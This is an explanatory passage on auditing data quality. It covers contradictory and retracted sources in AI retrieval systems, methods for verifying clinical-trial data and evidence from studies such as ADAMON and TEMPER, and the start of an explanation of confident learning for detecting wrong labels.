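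### False, outdated, retracted and contradictory documents

Each kind of faulty document needs a different check. If a statement was false from the start, an auditor can detect the error only by consulting a source outside the collection. If it was once true, the auditor needs to know what date it describes and what has changed since. A retracted paper may still contain true sentences, but readers shouldn't rely on them without other evidence, and the retraction notice is often a separate document. Contradictions are the only fault an auditor can find by searching the collection alone, but the auditor still needs an outside source to decide which document is wrong.

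Semnani and colleagues used this advantage to estimate how much of Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 short factual statements at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. For each statement, a program called CLAIRE searched the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting passages, looked up unfamiliar terms, and checked whether two passages were about the same person or thing. CLAIRE flagged 44 statements, and people who examined them confirmed a contradiction in 23, or 3.3% of the 700, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval would mean between 38 and 122 million contradicted statements.

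The 3.3% is a lower bound, because people checked only the statements that CLAIRE flagged. CLAIRE's precision was 52% (23 of 44), but its recall is unknown. If it found only half of the contradictions, the true rate is 6.6%. It probably does miss some, since its AUC was only 0.75 on a separate set of 478 statements that people had already judged. The annotators recruited for that set spent an average of 6.5 minutes per statement, even with the software's evidence in front of them. At that pace, checking 700 statements by hand would take 76 hours.

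The share of false statements in Wikipedia could also be lower or higher than the 3.3% rate of contradictions. When two articles disagree about a date, both statements count as contradicted, although usually only one is wrong. A false statement that no other article mentions doesn't count at all. Semnani and colleagues also give figures by subject, such as 5.6% for mathematics and 17.7% for history. These seem to include flagged statements that nobody confirmed, since even the mathematics figure is well above the overall rate.

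Of 331 contradictions that people confirmed, 55% concern numbers (23% involve numbers that differ by one unit, and 32% involve larger differences). We can't estimate the rate of outdated statements from this study because none of its seven categories isolates them, and CLAIRE sometimes mistook two statements about different years for a contradiction.

When a source contradicts itself, a system's answer can depend on which passage it finds first, because it may stop at the first one that answers the question. According to one Wikipedia article, François de Bourbon-Montpensier became duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia gives the year as 1492, when he was born. This example comes from FEVEROUS, a test in which models check claims against Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia also contains evidence against 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS labels as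 supported.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that AI systems often use retracted papers without a warning, even though retractions should be easier to handle than contradictions because journals announce them.

Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes that study and the magazine's own test of four AI tools for research, which used the same papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, mostly medical, between June and September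 2025.

| Test | System | Retracted papers tested | Used in answers | Used without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu's team | GPT-4o | 21 | 5 | 2 |
| MIT Technology Review | Elicit | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| | Perplexity | 21 | 11 | 11 |
| | Ai2 ScholarQA | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| | Consensus | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 93 | 74 | 27 or 28 |
| | Grok 3 | 93 | 69 | 37 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | 1 | 1 |
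| Labenbacher and colleagues | Nine tools | 15 | not reported | 2 to 8, depending on the tool |

The studies asked different kinds of questions, so their rates aren't comparable. Yao and colleagues asked which study had reached a particular conclusion. The correct answer was the retracted paper, so a tool was right to use it but should have mentioned the retraction. DeepSeek's low number isn't a sign of good performance, because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. Labenbacher and colleagues asked for an overview of a topic from its keywords, which is closer to how people use these tools, but a tool that failed to find the retracted paper was still counted as having avoided it.

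Labenbacher and colleagues also asked each tool to summarise each paper, state whether it was retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. The three tools made for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't get all five right for any paper. The researchers suggest that some of these tools search databases that their makers don't regularly update with new retractions, but the study couldn't test this.

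Models are poor at identifying retracted papers when they can't look them up. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models wrongly answered that 82% to 88% of the papers had not been retracted, often giving as a reason that the text they had received didn't mention a retraction. In about 49,000 usable answers about valid papers, they falsely claimed a retraction only 55 times.

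By accident, the set of valid papers included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the three models received the full text of these papers, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. Three papers is a small sample, but the result fits the models' own explanations. A model will probably use a paper's status if it is part of the text the model receives. Developers could therefore attach the status to every passage when they split a paper into passages.

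Chatbots are also unreliable at finding retracted papers in a list of references. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots 132 references, including 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by other people named J. Boldt, which suggests that they relied partly on the author's reputation.

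Looking up a paper's retraction status helps much more. After its poor result in June 2025, Consensus added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When MIT Technology Review repeated the test in August, the tool cited 5 of the 21 papers instead of 18. Such checks will probably always miss some retracted papers. Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, doesn't call its database comprehensive. Publishers also mark retractions in different ways, and researchers post copies of their papers on other websites, where a notice may be missing.

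### When a passage contradicts what the model has learned

A model given a faulty passage may still answer correctly, because it may have learned the right answer in training. Researchers study conflicts between passages and learned knowledge by editing the passages. *FIDES* (2026), for example, uses a passage that gives helium the atomic number 1. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without any passage, since otherwise there is no learned knowledge for the passage to contradict.

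Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, took 2,250 questions from three well-known tests and had a language model alter the passage that came with each. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.9% of the questions correctly with the original passages and 63.0% with the altered ones. The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to use the passage but override it where it conflicts with established facts. The second was a five-step procedure in which the model states the passage's answer, states its own answer, compares them, finds the statement that causes the conflict, and then decides.

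| Correct answers, by type of alteration | No passage | Altered passage | With the instruction | With the five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swapped for another | 43.7% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Statement contradicted | 40.7% | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Date or period shifted | 50.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting material added | 44.4% | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Average | 44.7% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 78.1% |

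Gemini did better with an altered passage than with none, probably because most alterations left other useful evidence in place. The fall from 84.9% to 63.0% therefore does not measure how often the model follows a wrong passage. The model also could not answer many of the questions correctly on its own, so the test includes cases that *FIDES* would exclude.

A harsher test comes closer to that rate. Chen and colleagues took 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied a passage that stated the misconception. Gemini answered 15.0% correctly. The other 85% include refusals and vague answers. Nobody measured how Gemini does on these questions without a passage, so we don't know how much the passages lowered its score. The five steps raised the score to 62.0%.

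Both remedies helped a lot with swapped names and contradicted statements, but made almost no difference with shifted dates, the alteration that comes closest to an outdated document. A model can detect that Ottawa isn't the capital of Australia, but what it learned in training about who holds an office may be older than the passage, so it often has no good basis for choosing between them.

The five steps also have a cost. They lowered accuracy on the original passages from 84.9% to 67.2%, presumably because the model sometimes rejected correct passages. Let w be the share of passages that are wrong. The procedure improves overall accuracy only if

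$$67.2(1-w) + 78.1w > 84.9(1-w) + 63.0w,$$

which requires w to be above 54%. Few collections are that bad, so it makes more sense to correct the documents than to make the model suspicious of all of them. Chen and colleagues present the procedure as a way to study conflicts, not as a general defence.

Three Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026 did better on the same altered passages, answering 76% to 79% correctly without either remedy. Part of their lead may come from the test, since Gemini wrote the alterations and may be especially easy to mislead with its own text.

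*FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes models that also make the opposite mistake, keeping to what they learned in training when the retrieved passage contradicts it. This is harmful if the passage is newer and correct. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) explains that some developers therefore train models to rely more on retrieved text, while others train them to resist misinformation. Each approach makes the other mistake more likely, unless the model can identify which source is right.

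### Counting errors by how often searches return them

Suppose a collection has 10,000 short documents, each containing one claim, and 100 of the claims (1%) are wrong. The system's log lists 50,000 passages that searches returned last month, including 4,000 from the 100 wrong documents. So 8% of what the model read was wrong. On average, searches returned each wrong document 40 times and each correct one 4.6 times. This could easily happen if the errors concern a popular subject or one that changes quickly.

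In general, if searches returned passage i a total of rᵢ times, and eᵢ is 1 for a wrong passage and 0 for a correct one, the error rate weighted by use is

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i e_i}{\sum_i r_i} = \frac{4{,}000}{50{,}000} = 8\%.$$

An auditor can estimate the quality of the collection by checking 200 documents drawn at random. This sample will contain two wrong ones on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. Checking 200 random entries from the log instead estimates the quality of what the model reads, and will turn up 16 wrong ones on average.

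The share of answers at risk can be higher still, because most systems give the model several passages per question. At five passages per question, the 50,000 passages were used for 10,000 questions. The 4,000 wrong passages could have affected as few as 800 questions (8%), if all five passages for each of those questions were wrong, or as many as 4,000 (40%), if each wrong passage went to a different question. An auditor should therefore record which question each passage was retrieved for.

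Real documents contain many claims, so the auditor also has to check claims individually. Suppose the 100 faulty documents are long, and only a quarter of the passages retrieved from them include the false claim. Then 2% of all retrieved passages are wrong, not 8%. Even a low rate of contradicted claims can affect many documents. Semnani and colleagues split 10,000 short blocks of Wikipedia text into 89,300 separate claims, or about nine per block. If 3.3% of claims are contradicted and the contradictions are spread evenly, 26% of such blocks contain at least one (1 − 0.967⁹).

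The log also helps auditors decide which documents to correct first. If 20 of the 100 wrong documents account for 3,000 of the 4,000 wrong passages, correcting those 20 lowers the weighted rate from 8% to 2%, as long as people keep asking similar questions. Without a log, page views are a rough substitute. Shi and colleagues count more than 250 million views of Wikipedia articles that cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction, although many of those readers never reached the citation.

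An auditor should draw most of the sample from the log, but add claims that could do serious harm, however rarely searches return them. A wrong dose for a rare drug may come up once a year and still injure someone, and a page that nobody has needed so far can suddenly become popular.

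## How do clinical trials check their data, and does checking more records help?

An auditor can't check every document in a large retrieval corpus, but many sponsors of clinical trials have tried to check every value in their databases. A sponsor is the company, university or other organisation responsible for a trial. Its staff visit the participating hospitals and clinics, called sites, and compare the database with patients' charts value by value, a process called source data verification. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research*, cite estimates that it accounts for 46% of the time spent on monitoring at sites and 25–40% of a trial's costs. Regulators now encourage sponsors to check fewer values and choose them carefully, and several studies have measured how this affects the data.

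### One blood-pressure reading

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) as 142 and writes it in the chart. A coordinator later types 124 into the trial's electronic form. The sponsor has several chances to notice the mistake before statisticians analyse the data.

The form's entry rules might reject any systolic pressure below 60 or above 260, which would stop 1420 but not 124. Another rule might compare the reading with the patient's previous one. If that was 155, the sudden drop can generate a query, a written question to the site. The coordinator then checks the chart and corrects the entry. If the previous reading was 130, 124 looks normal and generates no query.

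Next, a monitor may visit the site. Monitors check the trial for the sponsor and take no part in treating patients. A monitor who compares the database with the chart will find the mistake if the monitoring plan includes this value and the monitor reads both numbers correctly.

In central monitoring, analysts look for odd patterns in the pooled data from all sites without visiting any of them. They might compare the average blood pressure at each site with the average for the whole trial. Central monitoring and source data verification can't completely replace each other. If a site has 50 patients, one reading that is 18 too low changes its average by only 0.36, so central monitoring will miss it. If the site's measuring device reads 10 too high for every patient, the charts and the database still agree, so source data verification finds nothing, but the site's average is 10 too high and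 stands out.

If a site leaves many queries unanswered or its data look unusual, the sponsor may send a monitor sooner than planned, on a triggered visit. The sponsor can also commission an audit. In clinical trials, this usually means that people independent of the trial examine whether its procedures work, partly by checking records. A regulator can also send its own inspectors. The sponsor then locks the database, and the analysis uses 124 instead of 142 unless someone has caught the mistake.

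An independent data monitoring committee reviews a trial's results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. If patients on the new drug are having more strokes, for example, the committee may recommend stopping. Despite its name, the committee does not check the data for errors by comparing readings with charts.

### What the ICH guideline requires

The current international guideline on running trials is E6(R3). The European Union's medicines regulator, EMA, gives the dates it takes effect in the EU in *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The general principles and Annex 1, which contains the rules on checking data, took effect there on 23 July 2025. Annex 2, which covers matters such as data from routine medical care and remote data collection, follows on 15 January 2027. ICH's member regulators agreed on the text, but each decides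 when to apply it.

Under Section 3.10, sponsors should identify the factors that are critical to quality, meaning those likely to have a real effect on patients' rights and safety or on the reliability of the results. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, the readings are critical and the patient's height probably isn't. For each risk, the sponsor considers how likely and how serious the harm would be, and how easily someone would detect it. The effort spent controlling a risk should be proportionate to its importance.

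Where relevant, the sponsor also sets acceptable ranges in advance. Suppose it decides that no more than 5% of patients may lack a final blood-pressure reading, and the share reaches 7%. The sponsor must then check for a systemic problem and decide whether to act, and it must mention the breach in the trial's final report if the breach is important. Going over the limit doesn't invalidate the trial, but the sponsor can't decide after seeing the data that 7% is acceptable, because it has already set the limit.

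Section 3.11 of the guideline allows sponsors to check only a sample of the data against the source records, and to adjust the sample size if earlier checks justify it. Central monitoring can supplement site visits, reduce their number or replace them. Monitors should look for missing values, outliers and data that vary suspiciously little. When they find an entry error, they should make sure someone corrects it, dates the correction, explains it if necessary and documents who approved it.

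ICH gives no maximum error rate and no minimum sample, but a sponsor can set its own. Under one recent trial's protocol, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, monitors will verify all data on consent, eligibility, randomisation, the main outcomes and adverse events, but only 20% of everything else. They will make extra visits if the quality of data entry falls below a preset threshold.

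### Error rates by method of data capture

How many errors a check can find depends first on how the values got into the database. Garza and colleagues found 93 suitable papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled their error rates, leaving out nine extreme results.

| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction from medical records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |
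| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| One person types in the data | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Two people type in the data independently | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |

Abstraction means finding a value in a patient's chart and copying it out. This often requires judgement, for instance when a chart contains three blood-pressure readings from the same day. Error rates for abstraction also varied widely, from 0.7% to almost 28%.

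These four methods can do different jobs in the same trial. Staff may first abstract values from charts onto paper forms and then type the forms into a computer, so the errors from both steps add up. At the pooled rates, 10,000 values would contain about 657 errors from abstraction and 29 from typing. If a second person typed everything again, that would remove only about 15 of these 686 errors, because both typists would copy the same wrong values from the forms.

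An auditor who compares the database only with the forms will therefore miss most of the errors. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reports an average of 976 errors per 10,000 values, or 9.8%, in published audits that went back to the source records. Comparisons with the forms typically gave much lower rates, so a low published error rate may only mean that the auditor didn't check the source records.

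The pooled figures are old, and better procedures can probably reduce error rates. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of newborns exposed to opioids at 30 US sites. The researchers trained the abstractors and told them where in the chart to find each value, with second and third choices if it was missing. During the study, they also had other staff abstract some of the cases again, and they clarified instructions that had caused mistakes. The error rate was 1.04% of all fields, or 2.57% counting only fields that contained a value. The study had no comparison group, so other differences from the older studies may account for part of the improvement.

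### Full and partial verification

In *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015) measured how many errors remain after monitoring. They rechecked more than 3 million values from three completed trials with 2,566 patients against the source records.

According to *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, a supplement to Hamidi's review, the trials had used two levels of checking. Monitors verified everything for a quarter of the patients and for the first ten at each site. For the rest, they verified only selected items, such as consent, eligibility and serious adverse events. The second check found errors at every site, in 0.27% of the values for fully verified patients and 0.53% of the values for the others.

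The researchers calculated that monitors had to verify about 370 values to avoid one error (the rounded rates give 385). The two groups differed little on the variables most important to efficacy or safety. But monitors had verified some of those variables for everyone, so this part of the comparison is weak evidence of whether verification works. The study may also underestimate the benefit of full verification, because the fully verified group included each site's first ten patients. Staff were new to the trial at that point and probably made more mistakes.

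The same research group then compared risk-based with classic monitoring in *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023). They again checked the final data of completed trials against the source records, covering 323,174 values under risk-based monitoring and 1,716,087 under classic monitoring.

| Values still wrong at the end | Risk-based | Classic | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
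| All data | 0.40% | 0.37% | < 0.01 |
| Major efficacy data | 0.15% | 0.28% | < 0.0001 |
| Major safety data | 0.49% | 0.67% | 0.15 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in safety data could easily be due to chance. Errors in the main efficacy data fell by almost half and the overall error rate rose slightly, as one would expect if monitors moved their attention from minor to important data.

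The comparison was not randomized, and it rests on one trial with risk-based monitoring and three with classic monitoring, all at the same three Danish sites. The P values overstate the strength of the evidence, because hundreds of thousands of values from one trial share the same staff, forms and protocol. "Classic" monitoring was also only partial, with the same two levels of checking as in the earlier study. The researchers urge caution because error rates under classic monitoring varied.

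### ADAMON: assigning sites to more or less monitoring

The ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), gives better evidence because it randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to one of two monitoring methods. At 104 sites, monitors verified all data for all patients. At the other 109, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only a sample of patients, often as few as 20%. They increased the sample to at least half of the patients at sites with noticeable problems, except in the lowest-risk trials, where most sites received a single visit. The sites where monitors verified everything had 2.1 times as many visits, and monitors spent 2.7 times as long there.

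Auditors who didn't know which method a site had received then examined the files of 1,618 patients, spending an average of 2.6 hours on each. They counted major problems with consent, eligibility, treatment, outcome measurement, and the reporting of serious adverse events, but only if nobody had already fixed them. They found at least one such problem in 64.2% of the patients at extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the others.

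The raw percentages can mislead because the trials differed so much. In one trial 18% of patients had a major problem, in another 99%. Brosteanu and colleagues therefore compared sites within each trial, using the logit of the share of patients with a problem, p:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The estimated difference between risk-adapted and extensive monitoring was −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.40 to 0.33), where a negative number means risk-adapted monitoring did better. The whole interval lay below 0.60, the limit the researchers had set in advance for calling risk-adapted monitoring "not inferior".

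That limit was looser than they had intended. They expected problems in about 7% of patients, and a difference of 0.60 would raise that to 12%. The rate they found was closer to 50%, and from there the same difference means an increase to 65%. The result is still reassuring, because the upper end of the interval, 0.33, corresponds to an increase from 50% to 58%. So extensive monitoring might prevent major problems in up to 8 patients out of 100, or in none.

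Fewer serious adverse events went unreported under extensive monitoring than under risk-adapted monitoring, but ADAMON's main result does not show this difference. Auditors recorded 290 serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all. Under extensive monitoring, 23 of 128 (18%) were still missing from the trial's reports, compared with 50 of 162 (31%) under risk-adapted monitoring. That is 3.0 unreported events per 100 audited patients, compared with 5.8. These are raw counts, so differences between the trials may explain part of the gap. But ADAMON counted late and missing reports equally as major problems, although with a late report the sponsor at least learns that a patient was harmed. Reading whole charts probably helps monitors find such events.

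Neither method seems to have prevented problems. Patients who joined later had no fewer than those who joined early, even though monitors had been reporting problems to the sites. Brosteanu and colleagues suspect that many trials had needlessly complicated rules. In 227 cases, for example, doctors had not followed a rule about when to change a patient's treatment, and verifying more values would not make such a rule easier to follow.

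### TEMPER: choosing which sites to visit

If a sponsor makes fewer visits, it needs to know which sites have problems. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested whether warning signs in the central data can identify these sites, using three large cancer trials in a study called TEMPER (*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*). The warning signs, or triggers, included overdue forms, more than 5% of the data missing or under query, unusual numbers of serious adverse events, and a general sense among staff that something was wrong.

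The researchers paired 42 sites that had set off several triggers with 42 similar sites that had set off few or none. Monitors visited both sites in each pair, usually within four weeks, and recorded previously unknown major and critical problems.

| Visits that found at least one new problem | Triggered sites | Control sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any major or critical problem | 37 of 42 (88%) | 34 of 42 (81%) |
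| The same, without problems of repeat consent | 36 (86%) | 25 (60%) |
| The same, without any consent problems | 29 (69%) | 19 (45%) |
| Any critical problem | 15 (36%) | 8 (19%) |

If we treat a trigger as a flag, its precision was 88%: that share of visits to triggered sites found something. Visits to sites that looked fine found something 81% of the time. The difference of 7 percentage points has a confidence interval from −8 to 23, so the triggers may not have helped identify the sites where a visit would find something.

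They look better in the second row, which leaves out problems with repeat consent. Repeat consent means asking patients to sign a new form, typically because doctors have learned more about a drug's side effects. Many sites did this late, whether or not they had other problems. Without these cases, the difference is 26 points, with an interval from 8 to 44. The researchers didn't choose this analysis for its result, since an independent committee that didn't know which visits were triggered had recommended it before anyone saw the results. Even with these cases left out, monitors found serious problems at 60% of the control sites. A sponsor that visited only the triggered sites would have missed all of those problems.

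Only three individual triggers predicted problems even modestly: slow answers to queries, departures from the protocol, and general concern among staff. Two popular triggers, overdue forms and a large number of patients, didn't clearly help predict them.

Monitors made 94 visits in all, including ten to other sites with many patients, and found 312 major or critical problems. Very few were wrong values. Only 19 were discrepancies between important data and the source, while 222 concerned consent. Others were events that sites had never reported, including 25 serious or notable medical events and 12 trial outcomes.

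A follow-up study, *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, examined whether the visits had been necessary. Three experienced researchers proposed a central check or a change of procedure for each type of problem, and 87 people who work on trials judged whether these were practical. The study concluded that sponsors could in theory have prevented or detected 306 of the 312 problems (98%) without a visit. This is a best case, because some trials had problems despite already using some of these checks, and checking consent forms centrally also takes staff time.

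### Statistical monitoring

TEMPER's triggers were mostly simple thresholds. Statistical monitoring software instead compares every variable at a site with the same variable at all other sites. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that typically calculates at least 500 P values per site, such as one for average systolic blood pressure. The program combines them into one score and flags the site if the overall P value is below 0.05. The trial's staff then investigate.

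The study covers 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials. At 83% of them, the data looked less unusual by the time staff finished investigating. Some improvement would have happened anyway, because data that are extreme partly by chance tend to move back towards the average. De Viron and colleagues therefore applied the program afterwards to two trials that had not used it. In those trials, 24 of 43 flagged sites (56%) improved without any investigation.

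The gap between 83% and 56% suggests that the investigations help, but the true effect is probably smaller. Staff could close a case once the site's data looked normal again, whereas in the two comparison trials the researchers had to use the score at the end. The study also comes from CluePoints, which sells such software. Data that looks more like other sites' data isn't necessarily more correct, since a site that treats unusually ill patients should have unusual data.

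Still, this kind of analysis can find things that visits miss. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, mention a stroke trial in which one site had invented the data for 438 patients. Central monitoring detected the fraud after visits to the site had failed to. Visits can miss this kind of fraud because someone who invents a patient can also invent a chart that matches the database.

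### The Cochrane review

In *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021), Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, summarises the evidence from studies that planned their comparison in advance. It found only eight such studies, including ADAMON and TEMPER, and rated how certain each conclusion is.

| Comparison | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based or extensive monitoring | Risk of a serious problem 1.03 times as high with risk-based monitoring (interval 0.81 to 1.33) | Moderate |
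| Triggered or regular visits | Serious problems 1.83 times as likely to turn up on triggered visits (0.51 to 6.55) | Low |
| Central and local monitoring, with or without yearly visits | Serious problems found in 6.4% of patients with visits, 3.8% without | Moderate |
| Full verification, or targeted or remote verification | After targeted verification, 1.47% of values still needed correction | Low or very low |
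| Start-up visits to all sites, or only on request | No difference in recruiting or keeping patients | Very low |

A higher number means something different in each of the first three rows. In the first, it means more problems remained after monitoring, which is bad. In the second, it means triggers pointed to the right sites, which is good. In the third, it means people found more problems, and the group with visits has the higher number because monitors looked harder.

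The third row comes from START, an HIV trial with 4,371 patients at 196 sites. Visits found problems that central monitoring and the sites' own checks had missed, but none that seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results. The visits cost about $2 million, or roughly $36,000 for each additional patient found to have a serious problem if the two groups were about equal in size. Cochrane rates the certainty of the cost figure as very low.

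The best-supported conclusion is that planned reductions in site visits do little harm in trials that also have central monitoring. The evidence on how to choose which sites to visit is much weaker. None of these studies shows that a sponsor can safely stop checking.

### How many errors does verification miss?

All these studies compare one imperfect check with another. Hamidi and colleagues looked for research on the accuracy of source data verification and found 16 studies that reported figures. None had measured recall, the share of wrong values that monitors find, against a reliable standard. The researchers point out that sponsors have to keep calibration records for trial devices, but nobody tests the people who verify the data.

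There is some indirect evidence of how many errors monitors catch. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. In the trials that Andersen's group studied, full verification left 0.27% of values wrong and partial verification left 0.53%. If monitors didn't check most of the partially verified values against the chart, full verification caught roughly half of the errors. The true share could be higher, because monitors did check some of those values, or because the first patients at each site had more errors to begin with.

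ADAMON gives a more direct estimate of recall for consent problems. Monitors and auditors both examined the consent process for 1,402 patients, and at least one of them found a problem for 508. Monitors had reported 432 of these, or 85%. That is probably too high because it leaves out problems that both missed. If we count only the 210 patients whose problems still existed at the audit, monitors had reported 134, or 64%. This is too low because it excludes problems that sites had fixed because a monitor reported them.

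Tudur Smith and colleagues had experienced monitors verify the important data for all 533 patients in a trial for advanced cancer, then compared the results with the data the trial had already collected. The monitors failed to identify four patients whom the trial's staff had recognised as ineligible. They also missed 35 of the 495 scans in the original database (7%), although they found 125 scans that it lacked.

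Hamidi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why more verification rarely produces better data. If monitors overlook many errors, less verification makes little difference to data quality. But in that case, the comparisons above may show only that neither group of monitors found the remaining errors, and they don't show that those errors are harmless.

*Evaluating the evaluators* (2022) recommends that researchers create reference datasets with known errors and use them to measure how many errors each method finds, how many correct values it flags, and how long it takes to find a critical error. A sponsor could run a small version of this test by changing 100 values in a copy of its database before a monitor checks it. If the monitor finds 70 of them, recall for errors of that kind is about 70%.

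### Do the corrections change a trial's result?

Tudur Smith and colleagues analysed their cancer trial, whose main outcome was survival, once with the original data and once with the verified data. Verification corrected the date of death for 13 patients and found 29 deaths missing from the database. Two of the corrections moved a death by a whole year, probably because someone had typed the wrong year. Yet the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in the two treatment groups, was 1.18 in both analyses.

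The errors had so little effect because they were spread evenly across the two groups. Of the missing deaths, 15 were in one group and 14 in the other. If staff had missed deaths mainly in the group receiving the new treatment, the same number of errors could have made the treatment look much better than it was.

A secondary outcome did change: whether the tumour had shrunk, which doctors judge from scans. The odds of shrinkage were 2.45 times as high with the new treatment in the original data, but 1.67 times as high in the verified data. Most of the change came from scans that were in only one of the two databases, although people also disagreed about what some scans showed. We can't be sure that 1.67 is closer to the truth, since the monitors missed scans too.

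The researchers also checked survival much more cheaply by obtaining dates of death from the national register. They estimate that this cost £2,023, compared with £21,412 for verifying survival in the hospital charts. The register data gave the same hazard ratio and included one death that neither database contained.

Verification can matter more outside trials. Hamidi and colleagues describe an observational study whose data had passed through few other checks, and the errors that verification found would have affected its results. *Appendix 3* reports that the unverified data in a register of children's heart operations was missing seven deaths.

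Checking a value removes more errors on average when the data contain more errors to begin with. If a share e of the values is wrong and monitors find a share r of the errors, each value they check removes e × r errors on average. In the trials that Andersen's group studied, full verification removed about one error per 370 values, but those data had already passed through entry rules, queries and partial verification. For values copied from medical records at the pooled error rate of 6.57%, a monitor who finds 70% of the errors would remove 0.0657 × 0.70 = 0.046 errors per value, or one error for every 22 values checked. The disappointing results for full verification therefore don't apply to data that nobody has checked before, which includes many of the datasets that AI developers inherit.

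## How can software estimate the share of wrong labels?

The datasets that AI developers inherit can have millions of labels, usually with no source records to check them against. Machine learning researchers therefore often start with a program that looks for labels that seem wrong. Some of these programs only rank the records from most to least suspicious, while others also estimate how many labels are wrong. They all rely on disagreement between the stored label and either a model's prediction or other annotators' labels. If all of these repeat the same mistake, the program can't find it.

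### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the best-known method. It uses the stored labels and, for each record, a model's probability for every possible label. These probabilities must be held out, meaning they come from a model that wasn't trained on that record, because a model can memorise a wrong label and repeat it. One way to get them is to divide the dataset into four parts, train a model on three and apply it to the fourth, then repeat this until each part has been left out of training once.

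Suppose we have ten scanned pages, six with the stored label "letter" and four with the label "memo".

| Page | Stored label | Probability of letter | Probability of memo | Probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | letter |
| 2 | letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | letter |
| 3 | letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | letter |
| 4 | letter | 0.85 | 0.15 | letter |
| 5 | letter | 0.45 | 0.55 | none |
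| 6 | letter | 0.10 | 0.90 | memo |
| 7 | memo | 0.10 | 0.90 | memo |
| 8 | memo | 0.20 | 0.80 | memo |
| 9 | memo | 0.30 | 0.70 | memo |
| 10 | memo | 0.80 | 0.20 | letter |

The program first computes a threshold for each class, which is the mean probability of that class among the records labelled with it. If nⱼ records have the label j, and p̂ⱼ(x) is the model's probability of class j for record x, the threshold is

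$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat p_j(x).$$

For letters this is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.45 + 0.10)/6 = 0.70, and for memos it is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.20)/4 = 0.65.

A page probably belongs to a class if the model's probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If a page reaches several thresholds, the program picks the class with the highest probability. Page 6 reaches the threshold for memos, so its label is probably wrong. The label of page 10 is probably wrong too. Page 5 reaches neither threshold, so the program leaves it out of the count. A simpler program that always chose the likelier class would have flagged page 5 too. The thresholds also help when a model is overconfident about one class, because the threshold for that class rises along with its probabilities.

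The program now counts the pages by stored and probable label:

| | Probably letter | Probably memo | Pages counted | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored label "letter" | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Stored label "memo" | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Because page 5 is missing from the first row, the program scales each row up to the true number of pages with that label. Let Cᵢⱼ be the number of records with stored label i and probable label j, and n the number of all records. The estimated share of the dataset in each cell is

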